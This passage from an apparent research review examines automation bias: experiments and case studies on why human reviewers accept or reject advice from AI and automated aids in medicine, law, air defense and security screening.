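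Whether they are right depends on the reviewer's purpose. The system's record is a good reason to discharge the patient if the aim is to get as many decisions right as possible, because it is evidence about whether the patient has cancer, but it isn't enough if the reviewer is there to answer for each decision. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system far outperforms people on tasks they can't verify. The disagreement is therefore mostly about cases that a reviewer is competent to judge but the system judges somewhat better.

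### Acquiescence

Many psychologists describe thinking as a fast process that produces intuitions and a slow one that may correct them. In *Believing What We Do Not Believe* (2016), a paper on superstition and other powerful intuitions, the psychologist Jane Risen argues that the slow process doesn't always correct the errors it detects. For example, someone may know that knocking on wood can't affect their luck and knock anyway. Risen calls this acquiescence. In *Believing What You Don't Believe* (2015), a newspaper article about the idea, Risen and Nussbaum explain that people can recognize that a superstition is impossible and still believe it and act on it.

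A reviewer might acquiesce to a machine in the same way. They might feel that the computer must be right, recognize that this feeling is a poor reason to trust it in this case, and accept its answer anyway. This would fit the capsule student, who couldn't clearly explain their choice. It would also mean that pointing out an error to reviewers isn't always enough to make them reject it.

The comparison with superstition has limits, though. Unlike a superstition, a recommendation from a decent system is evidence, so a reviewer who yields to it may be reasoning well. Knocking on wood is also harmless. If people indulge superstitions mainly for that reason, they should be much less willing to acquiesce when a patient's life is at stake.

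A fairly simple experiment could separate acquiescence from a change of mind. Reviewers would see the advice, state the probability that it was wrong, and then decide whether to accept it. The penalties for accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice would be equal. Anyone who accepted advice they had rated 70% likely to be wrong would be acquiescing.

### Being wrong in company

Outside a laboratory the penalties are seldom equal, and a reviewer may follow a system they don't trust because overriding it is personally risky. Suppose the advice has a probability p of being wrong. Let A be the blame for accepting bad advice and R the blame for rejecting good advice. A reviewer who cares only about avoiding blame will accept whenever p × A is less than (1 − p) × R, or in other words when

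p < R / (R + A)

If people blame a mistaken override three times as harshly as a mistaken acceptance, a reviewer who wants to minimize expected blame will override advice only when they think it is more than 75% likely to be wrong. They will therefore accept advice they think is 70% likely to be wrong.

Some professionals do seem to reason like this. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers. Many didn't consider tools for predicting reoffending particularly reliable, but preferred to use them anyway because doing so reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions. American doctors face similar pressure from NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs. Doctors who prescribe against its recommendations may be flagged as "overprescribers", which can damage their reputations and even lead to the loss of their licenses.

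Paperwork can also encourage deference. If reviewers must write a justification whenever they override the system but not when they accept its recommendation, disagreeing takes extra work and exposes them to criticism. *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends that clinicians be able to justify accepting a recommendation, as well as rejecting one, with a reason other than that the system produced it.

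Time limits can leave reviewers no real choice. Jovchevski and colleagues cite reports that Israeli analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds on each target proposed by Lavender, an AI system used in the Gaza war. They argue that if the analysts didn't have time to verify the targets, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias. They also don't count deference caused by institutional pressure as automation bias. A reviewer under either kind of pressure may understand the system's flaws very well, so teaching them to trust it less would achieve little.

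### How jurors judge doctors who depart from AI

Doctors who override AI have some reason to worry about lawsuits. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked American adults to imagine they were jurors. Participants read about a doctor who was treating ovarian cancer at a hospital that used an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, the doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient was always harmed. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

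Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with new American participants, German adults and German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts rather than juries. The table gives the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

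| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,356 US adults (2020) | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| 1,202 US adults (2023) | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 248 German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

In every group, people judged the same treatment more favorably when the AI had recommended it. For Americans, the difference was about 1.2 points in 2020 and 0.4 points in 2023. It was smaller or less consistent in Germany. German doctors clearly penalized a colleague for defying the AI only when that colleague gave the nonstandard dose, while other German adults clearly penalized a doctor for it only when the doctor gave the standard dose.

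A doctor takes little legal risk by accepting an AI's standard recommendation and more by rejecting it. When the AI recommends an unusual treatment, doctors gain no clear legal protection by rejecting it in favor of standard care. Tobia and colleagues note that even a doctor who is extremely confident that standard advice is wrong would have some legal protection for following it, but they say the likely harm to the patient could and should outweigh that protection.

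Radiologists face a similar problem when they miss something that an AI system found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In one scenario, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Slightly more than 56% of participants sided with the patient when the scenario didn't mention AI, compared with half when an AI system had also missed the bleeding and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

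Jurors seem to be more lenient if they see that the radiologist took care. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment with 282 people, in which a radiologist wrongly overruled an AI that had flagged a brain scan. Nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it before seeing the AI's result. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said that the serious consequences of disagreeing with the AI discourage radiologists from doing so, and that patients then undergo unnecessary tests.

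These experiments measured how people judge doctors, not what doctors do. The participants also knew how each case had turned out, and every doctor who overrode the AI had been wrong to do so. A jury might be much harsher toward a doctor who noticed that the advice was wrong, wrote this down, and followed it anyway.

Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about the legal risk of departing from an AI system's assessment. But in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only two of 65 radiologists said they trusted the tool when it conflicted with their first impression. If their self-reports are accurate, deferring out of trust seems rare in this group, but a radiologist who distrusts the tool could still order an extra scan to protect themselves.

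### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Jovchevski and colleagues write that later investigations found the operators had followed the system's classifications despite seeing that it was unreliable. That would make the shootdowns examples of knowing deference, but the public records don't clearly support this account.

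The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry. The Patriot crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The crew sent a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power. With about one minute to decide, they fired.

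The crew had little evidence that the computer was wrong. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider airspace. They also lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The check they did make wasn't independent, because the computer also used a missing reply as one criterion for identifying a missile. The inquiry found that the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. American investigators concluded that the crew had followed the rules and, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), found no negligence on their part.

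John Hawley, an Army psychologist who led a study of the incidents, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how the second aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18, was hit. After the Tornado's loss, commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby to allow a second look before it fired. Radar interference then created a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready". He meant only to prepare, but in automatic mode the order let the first available launcher fire. The interceptor found no missile and hit the F/A-18 instead.

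By Hawley's account, this officer either didn't know or forgot what his order would do, so he didn't see a conflict and then defer to the computer. An Army board later recommended a reprimand because there had been enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the board's conclusion reflected hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable than it was.

Investigators thus established what the crews saw, how the Army had trained them and what they did, but whether the crews had doubts can only be inferred. The best evidence that some operators did comes from Robert Riggs, a television reporter who spent part of the war with a Patriot battery. His *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) describes operators seeing false targets and wondering whether they were real. The decision to put launchers on standby also suggests that commanders had become wary. But neither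 Riggs's account nor that decision shows what the people responsible for the two shootdowns were thinking.

Other evidence suggests that many operators had too few doubts. Hawley writes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) that tests had revealed problems with how the system classified aircraft and missiles, but that operator training never covered them. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) suggested that some of the skills officers needed to keep track of the airspace had atrophied. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, warned that the data were often too limited to identify the exact causes. The full American reports are classified and may contain more, but the public evidence fits excessive trust, which the Army encouraged, better than it fits operators suppressing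 their doubts.

### When an audience makes people reject good advice

Worrying about what others think doesn't always make people defer. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025), 220 people sorted 50 blurred images into categories such as "bear" and "bicycle". After each answer they saw an AI recommendation, which they knew was right 85% of the time, and could switch to it. A $5 bonus depended only on whether their final answer in one randomly chosen round was correct. Everyone then joined a short video call to learn whether they had won. Half knew in advance that the caller would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average.

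When the AI disagreed with them, people who expected this review switched about 72% of the time, compared with 79% for the others. Their final accuracy was also lower, at 78.2% compared with 80.9%. Almog estimates that in the extra cases where they kept their own answer, it was right only about a quarter of the time. The caller was a stranger with no power over participants' pay, so employees might react more strongly to a boss. The effect may also vary by race. In an exploratory analysis, nonwhite participants reacted more strongly, while white participants didn't react.

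The results may differ from those of the malpractice experiments because the audiences see different information. Mock jurors saw a single disaster that the AI's advice would have prevented, which makes overriding it look reckless, whereas the caller would see how often someone had relied on the AI, which could make accepting its advice look lazy. Almog also cites research suggesting that judges can use algorithmic recommendations to deflect blame for visible mistakes.

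The people who expected a review seem to have realized that they were using the AI badly. Before the call, 38 of 110 strongly agreed that they had made good use of its recommendations, compared with 55 of 110 in the other group. This is some of the better evidence that people will knowingly act against their judgment about a machine's advice, although these people did so by rejecting it.

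## Whether distrust leads people to reject advice

If people accept wrong advice because they trust a system too much, people who trust it less should check its advice more and accept less of it. The other explanations predict a weaker link between distrust and rejecting advice. People may distrust a system but not check it because they want to save effort, or accept advice they don't believe because they fear being blamed for overriding it. Warning people that a system makes mistakes will help only if the resulting distrust changes what they do.

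### Trust and acceptance

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed experiments that measured both trust and acceptance. They found that people who trusted automation more did not necessarily accept more of its advice. An earlier version of the review, in Patton's dissertation, gives the individual results. Patton searched Google Scholar and the main human factors journal and conference, and kept experiments that measured people's trust with a questionnaire and their acceptance by their behavior. Acceptance included following an aid's advice and switching automation on.

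The dissertation lists 25 correlations between trust and acceptance, which average 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with the other, so differences in trust accounted for only about 2% of the differences in acceptance. The correlations ranged from −0.23, where more trusting people used the automation slightly less, to 0.71.

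The correlation of 0.71 comes from an experiment with six people, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to nearly 1. Weighting each correlation by its number of participants barely changes the average, so small studies don't explain why it is low. Leaving out the experiments on turning automation on raises the average only to about 0.17.

Trust and acceptance change in the same direction when experimenters change the system itself. Patton and Wickens found that higher reliability increased both, but increased trust twice as fast. If a system gets worse, people will therefore tend to lose trust in it faster than they stop following its advice.

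Some of that lag is sensible. Suppose a reviewer answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time and learns that a system's reliability has dropped from 95% to 80%. The reviewer should trust the system less, but should still accept all of its answers unless they can tell which ones are wrong. Lee and Moray's comparison of trust with self-confidence also predicts a weak correlation between trust and acceptance, since someone who trusts a system but is even more confident in themselves may accept little of its advice.

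People may also compare the system with other sources of help. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes students who distrusted AI, citing its hallucinations and weak mathematics, but relied on it more than on human experts. Social barriers to asking people for help seem to be part of the reason.

### Trust and checking

Patton also averaged four correlations between trust and how much people looked at the automation or the data behind it. The average was −0.14, so people with more trust looked slightly less. Without one study, the average was −0.31, which would account for about 10% of the variation in looking.

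Participants in the omitted study could reveal more information before accepting or rejecting the advice. Patton excluded it because revealing information and making sense of it takes more effort than glancing at a screen. But revealing information is also closer to checking a recommendation, and in that study the more trusting people looked more (a correlation of 0.35). The other three correlations come from two studies with 41 people in total, so the −0.31 is not very reliable.

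A NASA analysis, *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023), gives some further support. It combined three experiments that tracked eye movements and measured three kinds of trust. People who trusted the automation's performance more looked at it less often. Trust in its process (how it works) and in its purpose (what it is for) was not reliably related to how often people looked. A questionnaire that blends all three could therefore hide a link that exists for one. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) similarly found that only trust in a chatbot's competence predicted whether people relied on it, and the effect was modest.

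People who distrust automation may also be too busy to check it. Patton describes an experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues in which people with a higher workload trusted the automation less but also spent less time looking at it. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports an experiment in which 17 military aviators handled several simulated tasks at once, with automation available for each. Neither their general tendency to trust automation nor their trust in this system predicted how much they used it. They were more likely to follow prompts to switch it on when their workload was high. But with only 17 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of trust.

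The best evidence that distrust leads to checking comes from *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), a fact-checking experiment. It showed 208 people eight claims each, along with an AI system's verdict on whether each claim was true. Participants could open two documents the system had used, and then chose to use its verdict or do more research. Those who trusted the system more used its verdicts more often (a correlation of 0.43) and were less likely to say they had based their decisions on the documents (−0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

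Checking may also have caused distrust, because participants rated their trust only after all eight claims. One said the system seemed less trustworthy when its verdict contradicted the evidence. The capsule students who saw an early mistake kept checking even after their trust had recovered, so people can keep checking for reasons other than distrust.

The reported correlations are also inconsistent. Warren and colleagues split participants into three groups that saw different kinds of explanation, and report that trust and acceptance were negatively correlated in every group (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). The groups barely differed in average trust or acceptance, so these figures can't all be right if the overall correlation is 0.43. One set probably has the wrong sign. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) repeats the figures but calls the questionnaire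 score "subjective reliance" instead of trust. The questionnaire covered people's intentions as well as beliefs, and a score that includes an intention to rely on a system will naturally correlate with relying on it.

### When the advice is wrong

Most of the advice in these experiments was right, so the overall acceptance rate is weak evidence of whether distrust protects people from errors. A few experimenters have separately reported how often people accepted wrong advice.

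In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), 126 people steered a ship on a screen and tried to work out which of six other ships was hunting or shadowing them. An aid highlighted the most likely suspect and was right 87% of the time. In two experiments in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), students steered a ship to avoid a collision. An aid recommended turning left or right and was correct 87.5% of the time in the first experiment and 75% in the second. The table compares these results with those from the fact-checkers and from the clinicians who judged fictional cases.

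| Experiment | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | When people rated trust | Correlation of trust with acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile ships (126 people) | Not reported (87% overall) | 71% | Once, at the end | Not reported |
| Collision avoidance 1 (72 people) | 72% | 68% | Once, at the end | 0.45 |
| Collision avoidance 2 (56 people) | 75% | 57% | Once, at the end | 0.59 and 0.67 |
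| Fact-checking (208 people) | 73% | 36% | Once, at the end | 0.43 |
| Clinicians (68 people) | 84% | 50% | At every recommendation | Not reported |

Half of the people looking for hostile ships also saw a reason for each highlight, such as how many of the last 15 moves a ship had spent shadowing them. This increased their average trust from 5.03 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale. They accepted 74% of the wrong advice, compared with 68% for people who saw no reasons, but this difference could easily be due to chance. A half-point increase in trust may also be too small to have much effect on what people do.

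Participants accepted 71% of the wrong advice, but they weren't necessarily careless. People working alone identified the hostile ship and its behavior only about half the time, so they had good reason to follow the aid. The aid also classified the other ships by how they responded to the participant's own moves. If a participant happened to steer in the same direction as a harmless patrol ship, both the participant and the aid could mistake it for a hostile one.

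In the first collision experiment, students accepted wrong advice almost as often as right advice. More trusting students accepted more advice overall. This doesn't show that less trusting students avoided more errors, because 28 of the 32 recommendations to turn were right. Students who accepted more advice also got better scores (a correlation of 0.62), so in this task a general wariness of the aid probably lowered scores overall.

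Trust and acceptance were more strongly linked in the second experiment. The correlation was 0.59 among students who saw how confident the aid was in each recommendation and 0.67 among those who didn't. Both figures are far above Patton's average, so trust may matter more in some tasks than in others. Acceptance also fell as the problems got harder and the aid made more mistakes, from 81% on the easiest problems to 64% on the hardest. Pharmer and colleagues think students noticed the mistakes and lost trust, but they asked about trust only once, so they couldn't check whether it fell.

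It is also doubtful that all of the "wrong" advice in the second experiment was bad. The aid was supposed to weigh safety against efficiency and the rules of navigation, and its advice counted as wrong if it recommended the worse turn overall. But students who followed the wrong advice passed an average of about 56 to 58 pixels from the other ship, while those who rejected it passed about 21 pixels away. Accepting the advice therefore seems to have been safer.

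### Do clinicians accept advice they distrust?

On average, the clinicians gave wrong recommendations lower trust ratings than right ones, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones. These averages don't show that clinicians often accepted advice they distrusted.

The experiment's averages don't show whether clinicians accepted wrong advice despite doubting it or because they failed to doubt it. For example, a clinician might rate every recommendation they believe at 6 out of 7 and every one they doubt at 3, and accept only those they believe. If they doubted half of the wrong recommendations and a sixth of the right ones, their average rating would be 4.5 for wrong advice and 5.5 for right advice, and they would accept half of the wrong advice. This is close to what the experiment found, even though this clinician never accepts advice they doubt. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers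 would have to compare each clinician's ratings of the advice they accepted with their ratings of the advice they rejected, and Choudhury and colleagues didn't test this.

The clinicians also saw the question about accepting or rejecting the advice before the questions about trust, so some may have chosen trust ratings that fit their decision. The rejections include 50 cases in which a clinician with a 45-second limit recorded no decision. Leaving these out raises the acceptance of wrong advice slightly, to 52%, and lowers the rejection of right advice from 16% to 13%.

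Two other results help explain why general measures of trust predict so little. The clinicians' trust in AI before the experiment had no clear relationship with their trust in particular recommendations, and they trusted recommendations less when they found the case difficult. Reviewers are likely to be least confident in their own judgment in difficult cases, so they may distrust the advice and still have no better basis for a decision.

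### What could distort the correlations

A single rating after dozens of decisions is a crude measure of trust. It may mostly reflect the last few recommendations or how a person tends to use rating scales. Acceptance of wrong advice is also hard to measure precisely when each person sees only a few errors. Each student in the first collision experiment saw four, so their acceptance rate could only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

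Random error in either measure weakens the correlation between them. If *a* and *b* are the shares of variation in the two measures that reflect real differences between people, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*a* × *b*)

If half of the variation in each measure is noise, a true correlation of 0.30 will show up as 0.15, which is Patton's average. Even then, trust would account for only 9% of the differences in acceptance.

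A narrow range of trust also weakens the correlation. If everyone in an experiment trusts the aid about equally, trust can't explain why some accept more advice than others. When a sample has only half the usual spread in trust, a correlation of 0.50 shrinks to about 0.28. This is unlikely to have affected the second collision experiment much, since students' ratings varied widely. Small samples make individual correlations erratic, but they don't consistently raise or lower the average.

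Comparing people with each other can hide a link between trust and acceptance that exists within each person. Suppose two reviewers each judge ten recommendations. One gives trust ratings between 5 and 7, the other gives ratings between 1 and 3, and each rejects the five recommendations they trust least. Trust perfectly predicts which recommendations each reviewer accepts. But both accept half the advice despite their very different average trust, so a comparison between them suggests that trust doesn't matter.

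Some study flaws make the link between trust and reliance look stronger than it is. For example, some trust questionnaires ask whether people intend to rely on the system. People may also infer that they trusted an aid from the fact that they followed it. Patton cites Sheridan's 1989 suggestion that people come to trust automation they depend on because they want to trust it.

### Following trust over time

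Researchers can solve some of these problems by asking about trust more often. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, asked 80 people to judge whether patterns of squares were more blue or more orange. After each answer, participants saw an aid's answer and could switch to it. They rated their trust in the aid 31 times over 300 patterns. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for half the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the others.

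Trust stayed about the same in both groups. However, when people and the aid disagreed, those whose aid was improving tended to switch to its answer more often over time, while those in the other group tended to switch less often. Neither trend was statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the groups was.

People may have been responding to doubts about their own answers rather than to changes in the aid. A reliable aid mostly disagrees with people when they are wrong, and people are often less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones. They would then switch more often as the aid improved, even if their opinion of it never changed. The trust ratings wouldn't show this, because people gave them only once every ten patterns and rated the system as a whole.

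### An experiment that could settle the question

A better test would randomly vary how much people trust the system while keeping its advice the same. For example, all reviewers could judge the same 50 cases with advice that is right 80% of the time, so each would see ten wrong recommendations. Half would first see a track record that made the system look 95% reliable, and the other half would see one that made it look 65% reliable.

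As in a test for acquiescence, reviewers would estimate the chance that each recommendation was wrong before deciding whether to accept it, and the penalty would be the same for accepting a wrong recommendation as for rejecting a correct one. They would also rate their confidence in their own answer, and software would log what evidence they opened. Since estimating the chance of an error might itself make people more careful, reviewers would skip the estimate on a random half of the cases.

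There is some evidence that changing people's trust in a system affects whether they accept its recommendations. Patton cites an experiment in which Bowden and colleagues changed how reliable people thought a system was, and trust and acceptance both shifted in the same direction. But the experiment doesn't show whether distrust helps people reject the recommendations that are wrong.

If distrust helps people reject wrong advice, reviewers who saw the AI's poor record should check more and accept less of the wrong advice, while still accepting most of the right advice. If they reject right and wrong advice equally often, distrust has made them more likely to reject advice but no better at telling which advice is wrong. They might also rate wrong advice as doubtful but accept it as often as reviewers who didn't see the record. In that case, making the evidence easier to open for a random half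 of the reviewers would help to show why. Reviewers who had been saving effort should start to check and reject more of the wrong advice, while those who were knowingly deferring to the AI should see that the evidence conflicts with its advice and still accept it.

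## Whether the cost of visual search decides what people accept

Some recommendations about an image are much easier to check than others. If an AI system draws a box around a spot on an X-ray, a radiologist can check it by looking at that spot. If the system marks nothing, the radiologist has to search the whole image to confirm that nothing is there. If people accept wrong advice mainly because checking takes effort, they should be better at rejecting a misplaced box than at noticing a missing one.

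### How a mark changes a search

People looking for one object among many similar ones often have to examine them one at a time, which psychologists call serial search. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, give the average time to find the target as

time = *a* + (*n* × *T*) / 2

*n* is the number of objects, *T* is the time it takes to inspect and dismiss one of them, and *a* is the time it takes to confirm the target and respond. The formula divides by two because people find the target, on average, about halfway through. If there is no target, they have to inspect every object, which takes *a* + *n* × *T*. If a mark points to the right object, they need only *a* + *T*.

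In an earlier experiment by the same group, people searched a room containing 32 objects, and *a* was about 4.6 seconds and *T* about 0.29 seconds. With these values, the formulas give about 9 seconds to find a target without help, 5 seconds to find it with a perfect mark, and 14 seconds to establish that it isn't there. Real searches are less orderly because people can skip objects of the wrong color or size, but establishing that a target is absent usually takes longer than finding one.

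A mark also attracts attention. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) suggests that people may be unable to ignore a bright box that appears with an image. The box would then affect where they look before they have decided how much to check. Both the effort account and the attention account predict that people will miss things outside the box.

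### Why people miss rare targets

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that Kunar describes, people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The problem also occurs outside laboratories. Fewer than 1% of screening mammograms show cancer, and when researchers slipped mammograms with known cancers into the normal workload of trained readers, the readers missed 30% of them.

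Wolfe and Van Wert give two reasons why people miss rare targets more often than common ones. People stop searching sooner when they seldom find anything, and they demand more evidence before they report a target. Eye-tracking supports the first reason, since people looking for rare targets make fewer eye movements and more often fail to look at the target. Some misses are slips by people used to pressing the "absent" key, but even when people can correct these slips, they still miss rare targets more often.

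When targets are rare, stopping early saves a lot of effort for each target missed. Suppose a full search takes a minute, and the last 30 seconds reveal 20% of the targets. If half of the images contain a target, the extra searching finds one target every 5 minutes. If only one image in a hundred contains a target, it finds one every 250 minutes. The extra time may still be worthwhile if the target is a cancer, but the searcher will almost never find anything by continuing.

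When an aid marks most of the targets, targets are even rarer among the unmarked images. In Kunar's experiments, 10% of the mammograms contained a cancer, but only about 3% of the unmarked ones did (20 of 695). Someone who knows this has good reason to search unmarked images less thoroughly, and will therefore miss more of the cancers in them.

### When each look takes more effort

An experiment without automated advice suggests that the effort of looking also affects what people look for. Rajsic, Wilson and Pratt (2018), in *The Price of Information*, showed people eight colored discs with a letter on each. People might be told to press one key if the letter *p* was on a green disc and another if it wasn't. There was always exactly one *p*. When six discs were green and two were red, the most efficient method was to check the two red discs, because if neither had the *p*, a green one must.

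When all the letters were visible, people still tended to look at the green discs that the question mentioned, and they took longer when there were more of them. This is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that would confirm an idea rather than refute it. In a second experiment, each letter appeared only when the person looked straight at its disc, and in a third, only when they moved the mouse onto it. Looking now took more effort, and people became more likely to inspect the smaller group first, especially with the mouse. They inspected about three discs per search with the mouse, compared with five when they only had to move their eyes.

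Slower searches might simply have given people more time to plan. To test this, Rajsic and colleagues ran a fourth experiment that periodically hid the letters, briefly or for most of the time. People who started with the long interruptions kept using the efficient method after the interruptions became short, so they had evidently learned a better strategy.

People searched in a less biased way when looking took more effort. When looking was easy, they used the extra looks to confirm the idea they had started with. A reviewer with easy access to the evidence might similarly look at plenty of it without seeking anything that contradicts the recommendation. This comparison is limited, since people in the first three experiments were right about 93% of the time and the bias mainly slowed them down.

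### Searching bags under time pressure

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, measured how much of an image people search when they have advice. Their 45 participants, who weren't professional screeners, looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. They glimpsed each bag for a fifth of a second, then uncovered it through a small window they moved with the mouse. Some had 10 seconds per bag and others 5. For half the bags, an aid first showed a red signal for a threat or a green one for no threat, but didn't show where any threat was.

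Half of the bags contained a threat, and the aid was right 85% of the time. In each block of 60 bags, it raised eight false alarms and missed one threat. A green signal was therefore right 22 times out of 23, and a red one 29 times out of 37.

People uncovered an average of 47% of the image for harmless bags and 27% for dangerous ones, because they could stop when they found a weapon. With the aid, they uncovered less of the harmless bags than without it. This was a reasonable way to save effort, since a green signal was rarely wrong. Searching less had no visible effect on how many weapons people missed, but each person saw only two threats that the aid had failed to flag, which is too few to reveal much.

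The aid led people to reject more harmless bags. Their accuracy on these bags works out to about 87% without the aid and 83% with it, while their accuracy on dangerous bags stayed at about 90%. This fits the effort account, because people could refute a false alarm only by searching the whole bag and finding nothing. It also fits excessive trust, since someone who believed the aid would accept the alarm even after a thorough search.

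Time pressure reduced accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7%. People with 5 seconds moved the window faster, but they uncovered less of the harmless bags and missed more weapons. They also relied more on their expectations about where weapons would be. In each half of the experiment, 70% of the weapons were in one quarter of the image, and people with 5 seconds missed about 5 percentage points more of the weapons elsewhere than of those in that quarter. People with 10 seconds found weapons equally often in both places.

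Rieger and colleagues found no sign that people under more time pressure relied more on the aid, although time pressure makes checking harder. One possible reason is that they had little to gain from relying on it, since people with 5 seconds were right about as often as the aid and people with 10 seconds were right more often. The time limit may also have been too long, since Rieger and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which more extreme time pressure did make people follow an aid more.

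### Rejecting an alarm and missing the knife

*Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) reports a different kind of mistake, made by professional airport screeners. The 99 screeners in the analysis looked for bombs, guns and knives with the help of a simulated explosives detector, which put a red frame around areas that might contain explosives. It marked 75% of the bombs, but 32 of its 80 alarms were false. For one group, all the false alarms were on harmless bags. For another, they were all on bags with a gun or knife outside the frame, and a third group got a mixture.

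Screeners rejected many of the false alarms, but those who saw misplaced frames found fewer knives, by about 8 percentage points. Detection of guns, which are easier to recognize, fell less. A screener could correctly decide that the frame did not contain a bomb, approve the bag, and let a knife through. Looking at the frame may have interrupted the search or made the screener feel that the bag had been dealt with. Some of the misses may have been less serious, because screeners got credit for a knife only if they clicked on it. A screener who accepted the false bomb alarm without marking the knife would be counted as missing it, but at an airport a colleague would then inspect the bag.

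The group with mixed errors saw half as many misplaced frames as the group that saw only misplaced frames, but missed about as many knives. If the frames caused misses only by attracting attention, the mixed group should have missed fewer. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners whose false alarms were always on bags with weapons learned to keep searching after rejecting a false alarm, whereas the mixed group couldn't rely on that pattern.

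All three groups rated their trust in the detector at about 3 out of 7, so trust doesn't explain the difference between them. Screeners also stayed careful when the detector marked nothing. In every group they found at least 90% of the bombs, so they must have found at least 60% of the ones the detector had missed. They had to search every bag for guns and knives anyway, so looking for an unmarked bomb took little extra effort.

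### Boxes on mammograms

Kunar compared three ways of showing people where a cancer might be. The participants had no medical training but first practiced recognizing cancerous masses. They then judged whether each of 1,000 mammograms contained a mass. Of the 100 that did, 60 had a red box around the mass, 20 had a box in the wrong place, and 20 had no box. Boxes also appeared on 225 of the 900 healthy images, so only about one box in five marked a mass.

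In the first experiment, 19 people did the task in two sessions. In one, the boxes appeared with the mammograms. In the other, people answered first and could then ask to see whether there was a box. They asked on only 34% of the images, and no more often when there was a cancer than when there wasn't. They missed more masses than when the boxes appeared immediately (32% compared with 26%) but raised fewer false alarms (17% compared with 30%).

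The effort account correctly predicts that people would seldom ask for a box, because asking took extra effort and they already had an answer. Some participants seem to have put in very little effort throughout. About 14% of the responses came within a fifth of a second, too fast for a real search, and Kunar discarded them. People usually didn't see a box, so the lower rate of false alarms doesn't mean that they became better at judging boxes. When they asked for a box and it was on a healthy image, they raised more false alarms than when boxes appeared immediately. They may have asked mainly when they were unsure, which would have made them easier to mislead.

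In the second experiment, 20 people always saw the boxes after giving their first answer, and then answered again. They missed 21% of the masses, compared with 29% when boxes appeared immediately. The improvement came from images with a mass and a misplaced box, which suggests that searching first protected people from being misled.

But participants reported only whether there was a mass, not where it was. Someone who believed a misplaced box and answered "present" was counted as having found the mass. Healthy images provide a clearer test, because any box on them is wrong. On healthy images with boxes, people raised about as many false alarms whether or not they had searched first.

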